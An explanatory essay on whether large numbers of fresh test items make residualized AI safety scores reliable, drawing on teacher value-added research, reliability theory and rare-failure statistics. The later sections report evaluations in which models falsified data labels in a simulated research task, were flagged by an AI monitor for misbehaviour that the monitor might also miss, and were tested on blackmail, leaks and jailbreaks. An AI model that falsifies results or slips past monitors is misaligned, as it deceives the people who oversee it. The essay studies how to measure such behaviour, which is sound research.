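# Whether unlimited fresh test items cure the noise problem that plagued teacher value-added scores

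## Value-added scores, residualized safety scores and what reliability means

A value-added score is an estimate of how much a teacher has added to pupils' test results, after allowing for how well those pupils were already doing. School systems have used such scores to help evaluate teachers, and critics objected that a teacher's score could change a lot from year to year. This was partly because a teacher gets one class a year, perhaps 25 children, and a few pupils who have a bad morning on test day can move the average.

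Researchers who test AI models for safety have a similar problem. A model's safety score partly reflects its general capability, and one remedy is to subtract that part. The result is much like a value-added score, but it seems to have a great advantage, because a program can write ten thousand new questions in a day and the model can answer them overnight. More questions reduce the error that comes from small samples, so how much they steady the safety score depends on how much of its error comes from that source. Separating the sources of error requires a few definitions.

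### The value-added score

*Value-Added Modeling*, an explainer from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of Mr. Johnson, who teaches sixth-grade maths. Statisticians predict each of his pupils' sixth-grade scores from their fifth-grade scores and some facts about their backgrounds. His value-added score is the average difference between his pupils' actual and predicted scores.

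Written as a regression, in a slightly simplified form of the one that Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, give in their review of the research, this is

Y = β₀ + β₁P + β₂X + T + e

Here Y is a pupil's score this year, P is their score last year, X is their background and school, T is the teacher's effect, and e is everything else. The estimate of T is the value-added score. The coefficient β₁ is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so a pupil who was ten points ahead last year is, on average, six to eight points ahead this year, whoever teaches the class.

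Some researchers work in two steps, first fitting the line without T and then averaging what is left over for each teacher's pupils. Koedel and colleagues point out that this can over-correct. If better teachers tend to get stronger pupils, the first step attributes some of the teachers' effect to the pupils' earlier scores and removes it.

Either way, the score is a comparison. RAND warns that no particular number marks acceptable performance, and that the scores are better for identifying unusually strong or weak teachers than for distinguishing between teachers who rank close together.

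### The residualized safety score

For an AI model the two-step version carries over almost directly. Let S be the model's score on a safety test and C its capability score, one number for general ability. Fit a straight line that predicts S from C across a set of models, with intercept a and slope b. The residualized safety score is then

R = S − (a + bC)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 40 and b is 0.5. A model with a capability score of 60 then has a predicted safety score of 70. If it scores 76, its residual is +6. A stronger model with a capability score of 90 has a predicted safety score of 85, so if it scores 82, its residual is −3. Somebody choosing a model to deploy may well prefer the stronger one despite its lower residual, because its safety score is higher. The residual shows only whether a model is safer than others of its ability.

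The regression for safety scores is fitted to data from only a few dozen models, whereas a school system's uses data from many thousands of pupils. Adding questions makes each model's S more precise but doesn't increase the number of models in the regression.

This kind of subtraction has a precedent in machine learning. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defined "effective robustness" for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Classifiers that are more accurate on familiar pictures also tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, and the two accuracies, once transformed, fall fairly close to a line. A classifier's effective robustness is its height above that line, so an ordinary classifier scores zero.

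### Why anyone subtracts capability

Much of the case for worrying about capability in safety scores comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They suspected that many safety benchmarks, the field's standard sets of test questions, mostly measured a model's general capability, and they checked this across 26 chat models.

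They began with the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering areas such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. This sum, the first principal component, was the capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance, so one number summarised the twelve benchmarks fairly well. They then oriented each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, and computed its Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ignores the distances between scores.

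| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives conversational answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
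| Human Jailbreaks | resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the paper correlated highly with capability. The paper's yardstick was the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 67.5%. MT-Bench's correlation with the capability composite was 78.7%, so by that standard it looks like another capability test. The yardstick is probably too low. A composite of twelve benchmarks is less noisy than any one of them, so almost anything related to capability will correlate better with the composite than with a single test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.90 between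 single benchmarks and its own composite, though that composite includes each of those benchmarks. Compared with 0.90, 78.7% leaves some room for MT-Bench to measure something besides capability.

All these figures are correlations, which describe a benchmark across all the models and don't give any individual model a score. Residualizing is a further step that Ren and colleagues did not take. They were unenthusiastic about it, noting that earlier work on image recognition had used metrics that control for capability but later researchers drifted away from them. They preferred benchmarks that leave capability out by design. Their example was calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated 95.5% with plain accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, correlated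 only 20.1%. Their objection to residualizing concerns researchers' habits and incentives, so it leaves open whether the method works when someone does use it.

### Whether anyone has published residual scores

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety tests for AI agents, is the closest work so far. It measures capability with two knowledge tests, regresses the models' safety ranks on their capability ranks, and correlates the residuals from one safety test with those from another. After this adjustment, resistance to harmful multi-step tasks and resistance to jailbreak prompts were still correlated, at +0.72 across 19 models. The paper reports correlations between tests and comparisons between developers, but it doesn't list models by residual. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which compares 56 benchmarks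 on 53 models, lists residualizing each benchmark on the first principal component as future work.

No one seems to have published a ranking of models by residualized safety score yet, so there is no published reliability figure for one. Any estimate has to be put together from evidence about the score's components.

Newer data also complicate the choice of S and C. Capability is easier to reduce to one number than safety, and Epoch AI now publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended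 to refuse more harmless ones. S therefore has to measure a specific behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and the slope b will differ between behaviours.

For some safety tests the slope may be close to zero. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models resort to dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. Wang and colleagues found correlations of −0.44 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.08 for resisting jailbreaks, though both figures changed when they added more models. However, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Where b is near zero, R is roughly S minus a constant, so there is little reason to adjust for general ability.

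### Reliability and its components

Give a set of models a test and their scores will vary. Some of that variance comes from lasting differences between the models and some from error. Reliability is the share that comes from lasting differences:

reliability = lasting variance / (lasting variance + error variance)

If the lasting variance is 30 and the error variance is 10, reliability is 30/40, or 0.75. This is also the expected correlation between two separate measurements of the same models, if their errors are independent and equally large. That is why researchers looked at how teachers' scores correlated from one year to the next. Koedel and colleagues report correlations from 0.18 to 0.64. Reliability depends on who is being compared as well as on the test. If the error variance stays at 10 but the comparison includes only models of nearly equal safety, with a lasting variance of 5,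 reliability drops to 5/15, or 0.33.

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, separates "error" into parts that behave differently. Each score comes from one model on one item (a single question, scenario or task) under one testing condition, such as a particular prompt wording or AI judge. The theory treats that score as the sum of an overall average, separate effects of the model, the item and the condition, an effect of each pairing of these, and a remainder. The variance of each effect is called a variance component. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) sets out this sum for AI systems graded by other AI models, with the judge as the condition.

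Two of the pairings need names. A model-by-item interaction means that some models happen to be good at particular questions. A model-by-condition interaction means that a change of condition moves some models' scores more than others'. With k items, each given under the same c conditions, the error that can disturb a ranking is

error variance = V(model × item)/k + V(model × condition)/c + V(remainder)/(k·c)

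and the generalizability coefficient, G, is the reliability that results from counting all of it:

G = V(model) / (V(model) + error variance)

The middle term does not depend on k, so adding items does not reduce it. In an invented example, the variance components are 30 for models, 600 for model-by-item, 10 for model-by-condition and 400 for the remainder. With 100 items and one condition, the error variance is 6 + 10 + 4 and G is 0.60. With 10,000 items, G is just under 0.75, which is the limit however many items are added. With the original 100 items under four conditions, G is 0.76, and this requires 400 answers from each model instead of 10,000.

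How reliable a score looks therefore depends on which errors one counts. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated data in which AI models rate 120 short texts by learners of English. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed at .91 to .94 on a standard index. When variation from the choice of prompt and model also counted as error, the generalizability coefficient (G) for a single rating was .74.

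Reliability is whether a score would come out the same if measured again, and validity is whether it measures what it is named for. Kishore built a bonus for long texts into the simulated judges, and the bonus did not show up in any reliability figure.

### Errors that move every model, and errors that reorder them

G leaves out any effect that a condition has equally on every model. Suppose three models score 88, 84 and 79, and a stricter judge takes five points off each. The scores become 83, 79 and 74, and the ranking stays the same. But if a developer requires a score of 80 before release, two models pass under the lenient judge and only one under the strict judge. The same holds for a harder batch of items, as long as every model answers the same batch. Kishore uses "relative error" for error that changes the ranking and "absolute error" for the total, including shifts common to all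 models. In the simulated data, counting common shifts lowers the .74 to .67.

Subtracting capability changes this picture somewhat, partly for the better. If a stricter judge lowers every model's score by five points and the analyst refits the line, the intercept a falls by five and the residuals stay the same. A confusing prompt template may lower weak models' scores by ten points and leave strong models' scores unchanged. If the loss shrinks in a straight line as capability rises, refitting changes the slope and removes the effect from the residuals completely. The part of a model-by-condition interaction that is unrelated to capability stays in the residuals.

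All of that assumes that the analyst tests every model under the same conditions and then refits the line. If a laboratory tests one new model with its own prompt and judge, and calculates the residual from a line fitted earlier under other conditions, the full five points go into that model's residual and therefore into its rank.

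## Why teacher scores changed from year to year

A teacher's value-added score can be well above average one spring and below average the next. She may have taught less well in the second year, or had a class that never settled down, or several of her pupils may have guessed badly on the test. To keep these explanations apart, it helps to write one year's score as a sum:

score = L + D + C + ē

L is the teacher's lasting effect, the part that would show up in any year. D is the change in her true effect, meaning how far above or below her own usual standard she taught that year. C is a class-level shock, which is anything that moved the whole class's results and was not her doing. The last term, ē, is pupil noise: the luck of individual pupils, averaged over the n pupils in the class. If the four are independent, their variances add up:

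V(score) = V(L) + V(D) + V(C) + V(e)/n

Reliability is V(L) divided by this total. Only the pupil noise term is divided by n, so a bigger class reduces it but not the other two sources of error.

Some invented but plausible figures show how much this matters. Measure everything in standard deviations (SDs) of pupils' test scores, and let the SD of lasting teacher effects be 0.12, that of class shocks 0.08 and that of a single pupil's noise 0.5. Leave D at zero for now. Squaring these gives variances of 0.0144, 0.0064 and 0.25, and in a class of 25 the pupil noise comes to 0.25/25, or 0.0100. Then

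reliability = 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0064 + 0.0100) = 0.47

With 100 pupils in the class, reliability is 0.62. With an unlimited number in the same room on the same test day, pupil noise disappears and reliability rises to 0.0144/0.0208, or 0.69. Almost a third of the variance in scores like this teacher's would still be error, so small samples were only part of the problem for her.

Noisier pupils would lower reliability for an ordinary class without changing that limit. If the SD of pupil noise were 0.75, reliability would be only 0.33 with 25 pupils but still 0.69 with unlimited pupils. For an AI model, test items take the place of pupils in this calculation, so the sizes of C and D in real schools have some relevance to AI testing too.

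### Pupil noise

Pupil noise is the easiest term to measure, because it follows from the spread of pupils' scores and the number of pupils. *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) estimated it for maths teachers in five large Florida school districts, using test results from 2000/01 to 2004/05. For teachers with fewer than five tested pupils, the average standard error of a score was between 0.46 and 0.92 pupil SDs, depending on the model and grade level. Most estimates of the real spread between teachers are between 0.10 and 0.30 pupil SDs, so those scores were close to worthless. The researchers dropped every teacher with fewer than 15 pupils in a year, but pupil noise still made up roughly 30 to 60% of the variance in the remaining teachers' scores.

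The amount of noise also depended on the test. Florida gave its pupils two maths tests, a version of a nationally used exam and the state's own test, which counted towards school grades. With the same pupils and the same models, noise accounted for about 43% of the variance in teacher scores on the national exam and about 30% on the state's test. Choosing a different test can therefore reduce noise, as a larger class does. But the state's test didn't reliably make scores more stable, since year-to-year correlations were higher than on the national exam in some districts and lower in others.

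Pupil noise makes small groups more likely than large ones to land at the top or bottom of a ranking. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) documented this for whole schools. Each year North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest average gains. Over four years, more than a quarter of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, and the smallest schools were 23 times as likely to win as the largest. The state also sent assistance teams to the schools with the poorest results, and all but one of the elementary schools that got a team were among the smallest 40%. Small schools can hardly have been both the best and the worst in the state, but their averages varied more than those of large schools.

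Scores were still somewhat unstable in large schools, however. In the smallest fifth of schools, 56% of the variance in average gains came from pupil noise and other temporary causes. In the largest fifth, which were about four times as big, the figure was 34%. If pupil noise had been the only temporary cause, and lasting differences between schools had been equally large in both groups, the figure for the largest schools would have been about 24%. The gap is a rough sign that something else was moving the scores of entire schools.

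### What remained after the correction

In Florida, the correlation between a teacher's scores in consecutive years was 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers and 0.3 to 0.7 for middle school teachers. Only about a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year stayed there the next, and about one in ten fell to the bottom fifth. If the scores had been pure noise, both figures would have been one in five.

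To find out how much of this was due to small classes, McCaffrey and colleagues compared how much each teacher's scores varied over the years with how much they should have varied from pupil noise alone. The scores varied more than pupil noise could explain, and the researchers called the excess "non-persistent change". It includes both D and C, which their method could not separate.

With pupil noise excluded, non-persistent change made up 46 to 54% of the remaining variance for elementary teachers and 30 to 40% for middle school teachers, depending on the model. Lasting effects made up the rest, roughly half for elementary teachers and two thirds for middle school teachers. Those shares are the reliability that each group's scores would have had with unlimited pupils. A single year's score had an average reliability of about 0.3 for elementary teachers and 0.4 for middle school teachers,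 so unlimited pupils would have helped a lot but still left the elementary scores at about 0.5. The limit of 0.69 in the invented example is higher than the limit in the Florida elementary data.

(The Florida researchers call this quantity "stability". They keep "reliability" for the share of variance that reflects anything about the teacher's year except pupil noise, temporary changes included.)

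An early version of a North Carolina study by Dan Goldhaber and Michael Hansen, summarised by McCaffrey and colleagues, also found that teachers' scores changed from year to year, with correlations of about 0.3 in reading and 0.5 in maths. Noise from pupils caused much of the change, and it fell as the number of pupils rose. But even teachers with many pupils had scores that varied significantly over time, and the teachers' recorded characteristics did not explain this variation.

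Middle school teachers' scores were steadier even after the correction for pupil noise, and the reason is not settled. One likely reason is that most of them teach several classes a day, so a shock to one class affects only part of the teacher's score, and shocks to different classes partly cancel. An elementary teacher usually has the same class all day, so she gets only one draw of C a year, however many children she teaches.

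### Shocks to a whole class

Kane and Staiger's examples of possible shocks include a disruptive pupil, the chemistry between a teacher and a class, bad weather on the day of the test, and a dog barking in the car park. McCaffrey and colleagues add the match between the questions on that year's test and the topics the teacher happened to stress. If the test has four questions on fractions and the teacher spent March on fractions, every pupil in the class benefits, so doubling the number of pupils would not average out the effect.

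Some of these shocks affect what children learn, while others affect only their scores. A disruptive pupil may well make the class lose several weeks of maths. That loss still counts as error in an estimate of the teacher's lasting effect, because the pupil probably won't be in her class next year.

It is hard to tell from test scores alone whether a class did well because of a shock or because of its teacher. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by using an outcome that teachers can't affect. New York City's schools measure their pupils' heights every year as part of a fitness check. For a panel of more than 360,000 pupils, the researchers replaced this year's and last year's test scores with heights, then calculated each teacher's "effect" on height in the usual way.

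Teachers' estimated effects on height were nearly as large as their effects on schoolwork. In fourth grade, the standard deviation of teacher effects was about 0.22 for height, 0.29 for maths and 0.26 for English. Taken literally, a teacher one standard deviation above average added about two thirds of an inch to each child's height.

To test whether pupil noise explained the apparent teacher effects on height, the researchers randomly reassigned pupils to teachers 499 times and recalculated the effects. Chance alone produced effects with an average SD of about 0.05, far below the 0.22 estimated from the actual classes. They also checked whether schools assigned tall children to particular teachers. Over 60% of schools seemed to group pupils into classes by earlier maths scores, but only about 10% by earlier height. A teacher whose pupils grew fast one year was no more likely to have fast-growing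 pupils the next. The correlation between years was about zero or slightly negative for height, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for maths.

So something had made the children in some classes come out tall as a group, and it had gone by the following year. C behaves the same way. When the researchers fitted models with a separate term for class shocks, the standard deviation of teacher effects on height fell to zero in most versions, and in the others it was no larger than chance would produce.

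Bitler and colleagues don't identify the cause. A school employee, usually the physical education teacher, measured the students' heights, and a device set an inch wrong for one class would shift that class's average by about a third of a standard deviation. Careless measurement probably isn't the full explanation, because a national survey of younger children showed a similar pattern even though trained staff measured height by a standard procedure.

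This evidence shows that a common kind of value-added model can mistake a temporary shock to a class for a teacher's effect, and that shocks big enough to matter do happen. The size of these shocks in maths has to be estimated from maths scores. In models that separated out temporary class-level variation, teacher effects on maths and English had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.20, compared with 0.21 to 0.34 in the simpler models without school adjustments. Some of the variation the fuller models removed may have been real change in teaching from one year to the next.

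News coverage of the height result led some people to conclude that value-added scores were meaningless. The researchers rejected this conclusion in a Brookings commentary, *Can a teacher really impact student height*. Models that use several years of classes per teacher showed no effect on height but did show effects on learning. The researchers were warning about the simpler models, which many school districts were using to evaluate staff.

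### Changes in the teaching itself

Teachers also have good and bad years. A new baby, an illness or an unfamiliar curriculum could lower a teacher's true effect for a while, and a good training course could raise it. McCaffrey and colleagues suspected that much of the non-persistent change they found was of this kind, mainly because performance in other jobs also fluctuates. The output of textile workers on piece rates correlated at about 0.9 from one week to the next but only about 0.55 over longer periods. For salespeople, university staff and baseball players, the correlations across months or years were mostly between 0.2 and 0.7, about the same as for teachers.

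That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the figures for other occupations contain shocks as well. A salesperson's year depends on the territory and the economy, and a baseball player's on injuries and opponents. The figures show that measured performance is unstable in many occupations and that teachers' scores are not unusually bad by that standard, but not how much of the instability comes from the person. The Florida researchers also tried to explain the non-persistent changes with teachers' experience, degrees and in-service training. These accounted for less than 1% of the variance in such changes among elementary teachers and 2 to 7% among middle school teachers. The data did not cover illness or family trouble, so D could still be large.

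With one class a year, it is impossible to tell D from C using the scores. Whether that matters depends on what the school wants to know. If it is paying a bonus for this year's work, D is part of what it wants to reward. In the invented example, if the whole 0.0064 were real change in teaching, with no class shocks, a score from 25 pupils would measure this year's teaching with a reliability of 0.0208/0.0308, or 0.68, and unlimited pupils would make it perfect. If the school is deciding whether to give the teacher a permanent job, it wants to know L, and the limit on reliability is still 0.69. The height study makes it hard to accept that all the year-to-year variation is real change in teaching, because teachers also appeared to have good years for pupils' height, which they don't affect.

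Real changes may also accumulate, which researchers call drift. If a teacher gradually improves over a decade, her scores two years apart will be more alike than her scores eight years apart. Kane and Staiger found drift in North Carolina's elementary schools. The correlation between schools' average maths gains one year apart was 0.41, far below a perfect 1, but it fell by only about 20% with each further year between them.

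They used this pattern to separate temporary causes from slow ones. If slow change alone had lowered the correlation by 20% a year, scores one year apart should have had a correlation of 0.8. The observed correlation was 0.41, so the difference, about 39% of the variance, had to come from causes that did not last into the next year. For average score levels, with no subtraction of the previous year's score, the same reasoning gives 13%. Levels are steadier partly because the same neighbourhoods send their children to the same schools every year, which does not reflect the quality of teaching. Staff turnover probably caused some of the slow change in both measures, because 10 to 15% of the state's teachers left their posts each year.

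For individual teachers, the evidence on drift is mixed. McCaffrey and colleagues found signs of it in some Florida districts with some models, but models without drift generally fitted as well or better. They had only five years of scores, a short period for detecting slow change. In the final version of *Is it Just a Bad Class*, Goldhaber and Hansen (2013) followed fifth-grade teachers in North Carolina over longer periods. They found a permanent component of performance, but with their model they estimated it to be considerably smaller than many staffing policies assume.

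### Averaging years and shrinking scores

Defenders of value-added scores knew about this instability and had an answer to it, which was to use more than one year. Each new year brings new pupils, a new class and a new test day, so averaging reduces C, D and pupil noise together. If one year's score has reliability R, and the errors in different years are independent, the average of k years has reliability

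kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The invented example then gives these results:

| Data behind the score | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One class of 25 | 0.47 |
| One class of 100 | 0.62 |
| One class with unlimited pupils | 0.69 |
| Two years, 25 pupils a year | 0.64 |
| Three years, 25 pupils a year | 0.72 |
| Four years, 25 pupils a year | 0.78 |

A school learns much more about a teacher from a hundred pupils spread over four years than from a hundred in one class. Three ordinary years of data, with 75 pupils in all, are slightly better than one year with an unlimited number of pupils.

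The Florida figures show the same pattern. For elementary teachers, McCaffrey and colleagues calculated an average reliability of about 0.45 with two years of scores and 0.55 with three, which is above the limit of roughly 0.5 for a single year with unlimited pupils. For middle school teachers, the figures were 0.56 and 0.66. Each further year adds less. By the formula above, an elementary teacher would need about ten years of scores to reach 0.8. The assumption that her lasting effect stays constant becomes doubtful over ten years, and an average would blur any real change.

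When Kane and Staiger predicted schools' future results from past ones, an optimally weighted average of several years explained more than twice as much of the variance as a single year did. Older results got more weight where one year's score was unreliable and where lasting differences between schools changed slowly. In most cases, a simple average provided more than half of the benefit.

Errors remained common in decisions about individual teachers. Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, estimated that using value-added scores to compare an upper elementary teacher with the average would give the wrong answer about 35% of the time with one year of data and 25% with three. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so even one year's score is informative, but tripling the data removes less than a third of the errors.

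Whether that is good enough depends on how the scores are used. McCaffrey and colleagues considered a policy of giving permanent jobs only to the best 60% of teachers. If districts knew each teacher's lasting effect exactly, this would raise the average effectiveness of tenured teachers by about 0.04 pupil SDs. With one year's scores, the gain would be 47% smaller for elementary teachers and 38% smaller for middle school teachers. With two years' scores, it would be about a third smaller for elementary teachers and a quarter smaller for middle school teachers. They thought these losses tolerable if districts used several years of data, but were more troubled by how small the gain would be even with perfect knowledge.

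The defenders' other tool is shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain score towards the average. The usual method multiplies each teacher's score by an estimate of its reliability. If a class of 25 in the invented example scored 0.20 above average, the best forecast of the teacher's lasting effect is 0.47 × 0.20, or about 0.09. Shrinkage makes forecasts less extreme and, where class sizes differ, keeps a teacher with eight pupils from topping the list by luck. It doesn't make the scores more reliable. If every teacher has the same amount of data, it multiplies all their scores by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking.

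Shrinkage can also go wrong, in a way that more data makes worse. Bitler and colleagues compare two formulas for the multiplier. In the notation used here, and with D and C combined into one term for temporary variation, the fuller one is

V(L) / (V(L) + V(C) + V(e)/n)

Many practical systems leave out V(C), so they count class shocks as differences between teachers. In the invented example, such a system would estimate the teacher variance as 0.0208 when the true figure is 0.0144. Its multiplier for a class of 25 is 0.68, so it forecasts a lasting effect of about 0.14 for the class that came out 0.20 above average. As n grows, the multiplier approaches 1, so with unlimited pupils the system would report the full 0.20 with no uncertainty, although the best forecast would be 0.14.

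To estimate V(C) separately, a school system needs data from at least two classes for each of many teachers. Pupil noise and class shocks differ from year to year, so the variation that a teacher's scores share across years estimates V(L). Subtracting V(L) and pupil noise from the total variance leaves V(C). Adding more pupils to a single class can't provide this information. In the New York data, the average teacher had only two years of classes.

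### Errors that last

A score can also be stable because the same error recurs each year. If a principal gives the same teacher the most motivated pupils every year, and the model does not fully adjust for it, her score will be too high every year. This error becomes part of the estimate of L, which raises the year-to-year correlation and makes the score look more reliable.

McCaffrey and colleagues compared several value-added models in Florida. The model that estimates β₁, the coefficient on last year's score, from the data gave clearly steadier teacher scores than the others. Its year-to-year correlations were higher by about 0.10 to 0.14 for elementary teachers and 0.23 for middle school teachers. Its pupil noise was almost the same as that of a model that subtracts last year's score, so less noise could not explain the steadier scores. The researchers concluded that a single earlier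 test score had not captured all the differences between pupils, and that some teachers were getting the better pupils year after year. The effect was larger in middle schools, where a teacher may take the advanced maths group every year.

Critics put more weight on how pupils are assigned to teachers than on noise. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, cites a study that used a value-added model to show that pupils' fifth-grade teachers were good predictors of their fourth-grade scores. A fifth-grade teacher can't have affected the previous year's test, so the model must have been picking up differences in which pupils each teacher was given. Later researchers questioned how robust that test is. Bitler and colleagues also review experimental evidence against the criticism. In Los Angeles, Kane and Staiger randomly assigned teachers to classrooms within schools and found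 that the teachers' earlier value-added scores were generally unbiased predictors of how their new classes did. A larger project later repeated the result.

The experiments make it unlikely that value-added scores mostly reflected which pupils each teacher was given, at least within schools. But there was considerable room for this kind of error, because about a third of the New York schools appeared to give the same teachers pupils of similar maths ability every year. If the scores don't fully adjust for ability, a ten-year average contains the same error as a single year's score.

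## The error that fresh test items do remove

Schools can't make classes much bigger to reduce the noise that individual pupils add to a teacher's score, but AI developers can give a model thousands more questions and almost eliminate the equivalent error in its score.

### The square-root law

Suppose a model answers n questions and gets 1 for each safe answer and 0 for each unsafe one. Let p be the share of safe answers it would give across all possible questions of that kind. The mark on a single question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). If the questions are independent, their variances add up, and the total of n marks has variance np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and p:

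SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that is safe 90% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.09. With 100 questions the standard error is √(0.09/100), or 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.3 points.

| Questions | Standard error | Range that contains about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84% to 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.095 points | 89.8% to 90.2% |

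A tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many questions. A teacher with 25 pupils a year would need 100 years to reduce her pupil noise tenfold.

The effect on reliability is just as large. Suppose the true safe rates of a group of models centre on 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling is the only source of error. If each model answers 100 questions of its own, the variance in true rates and the error variance are both 9, so reliability is 0.5. With 1,000 questions it is 0.91, and with 10,000 it is 0.99. Existing safety benchmarks are often already long enough to benefit, and they tend to have high split-half reliability, meaning that models rank in much the same order on two random halves of the questions.

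These statistics are not new. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set them out for language models when developers mostly published test scores without error bars. It also covers marks between 0 and 1, where the variance of the marks replaces p(1 − p).

### Rare failures

The formula stops working when a test finds no failures, which is the result developers hope for with the most dangerous behaviour. If a model gives 100 safe answers out of 100, the estimated p is 1 and the standard error is zero, as if the model were certain never to fail. This is an extreme case of a problem that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes. The usual error bars suit tests with thousands of items but tend to be much too narrow on small, specialised ones.

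A different calculation handles a clean result. Let q be the failure rate, so that the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which such a result would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

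If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Doctors have used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without deaths or complications. Fifty operations without complications are compatible with a complication rate of up to about 6%. For an AI model, 100 answers without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%, and 10,000 put it at about 0.03%.

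Some safety tests are now this large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which two models each continued 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff, while an AI monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The new model, GPT-6 Astra, got 34 flags at level 3 or above, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 73. If the tasks are independent, luck would typically produce a gap of about 10 between two such counts, so a gap of 39 is very probably real. In a test of 1,000 tasks, each model would have had about one such flag. Neither model got a level 4 flag, which puts the rate of such flags below about 1 in 18,000, though this bound doesn't cover misbehaviour the monitor misses.

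Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. In 20,000 further runs the prompt explained what harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified none, so the upper bound on its rate there is 0.015%. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. A hundred runs were enough to detect a rate that high, but at Astra's 0.17% rate, a test of that size would find no falsified labels about 84% of the time. As models get safer, small tests more often find no failures, and only large tests can tell the models apart.

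Measuring a rare failure rate takes more data than bounding it. With n answers and a failure rate of q, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(nq), where nq is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes 10,000 answers at a failure rate of 1% and 10 million at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports this problem with a small model that the researchers had trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 attempts each, the trained model and the original typically had no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Showing that it had took a few hundred thousand attempts. As a shortcut, the paper proposes pushing the model back in the direction it came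 from until failures become common, measuring the rate there, and extrapolating. Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs both versions of the model and their full word-by-word probabilities, which outside testers often can't get.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for any maximum number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. Cheap items lower that rate by allowing more trials. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes three million clean answers, which is feasible for short questions but very expensive for tasks that take an AI agent hours.

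### Question noise and answer noise

The standard error covers two kinds of luck. Another set of questions might have suited the model better or worse, and the model might have answered the same questions differently on another run, since it usually picks its words partly at random. The variance of a single mark is the sum of the two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question

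The first part is question noise and the second is answer noise. Two models could both be safe 90% of the time. One has a 10% chance of failing on every question, so its variance of 0.09 is all answer noise. The other always fails on one question in ten and never on the rest, so its variance, also 0.09, is all question noise. If each question gets one answer, the two scores have the same standard error. Asking each question several times would reduce it only for the first model.

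With n questions and K answers to each,

V(score) = (question variance + answer variance/K)/n

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. Taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Asking four times as many questions once each requires the same number of answers but reduces the variance by three quarters.

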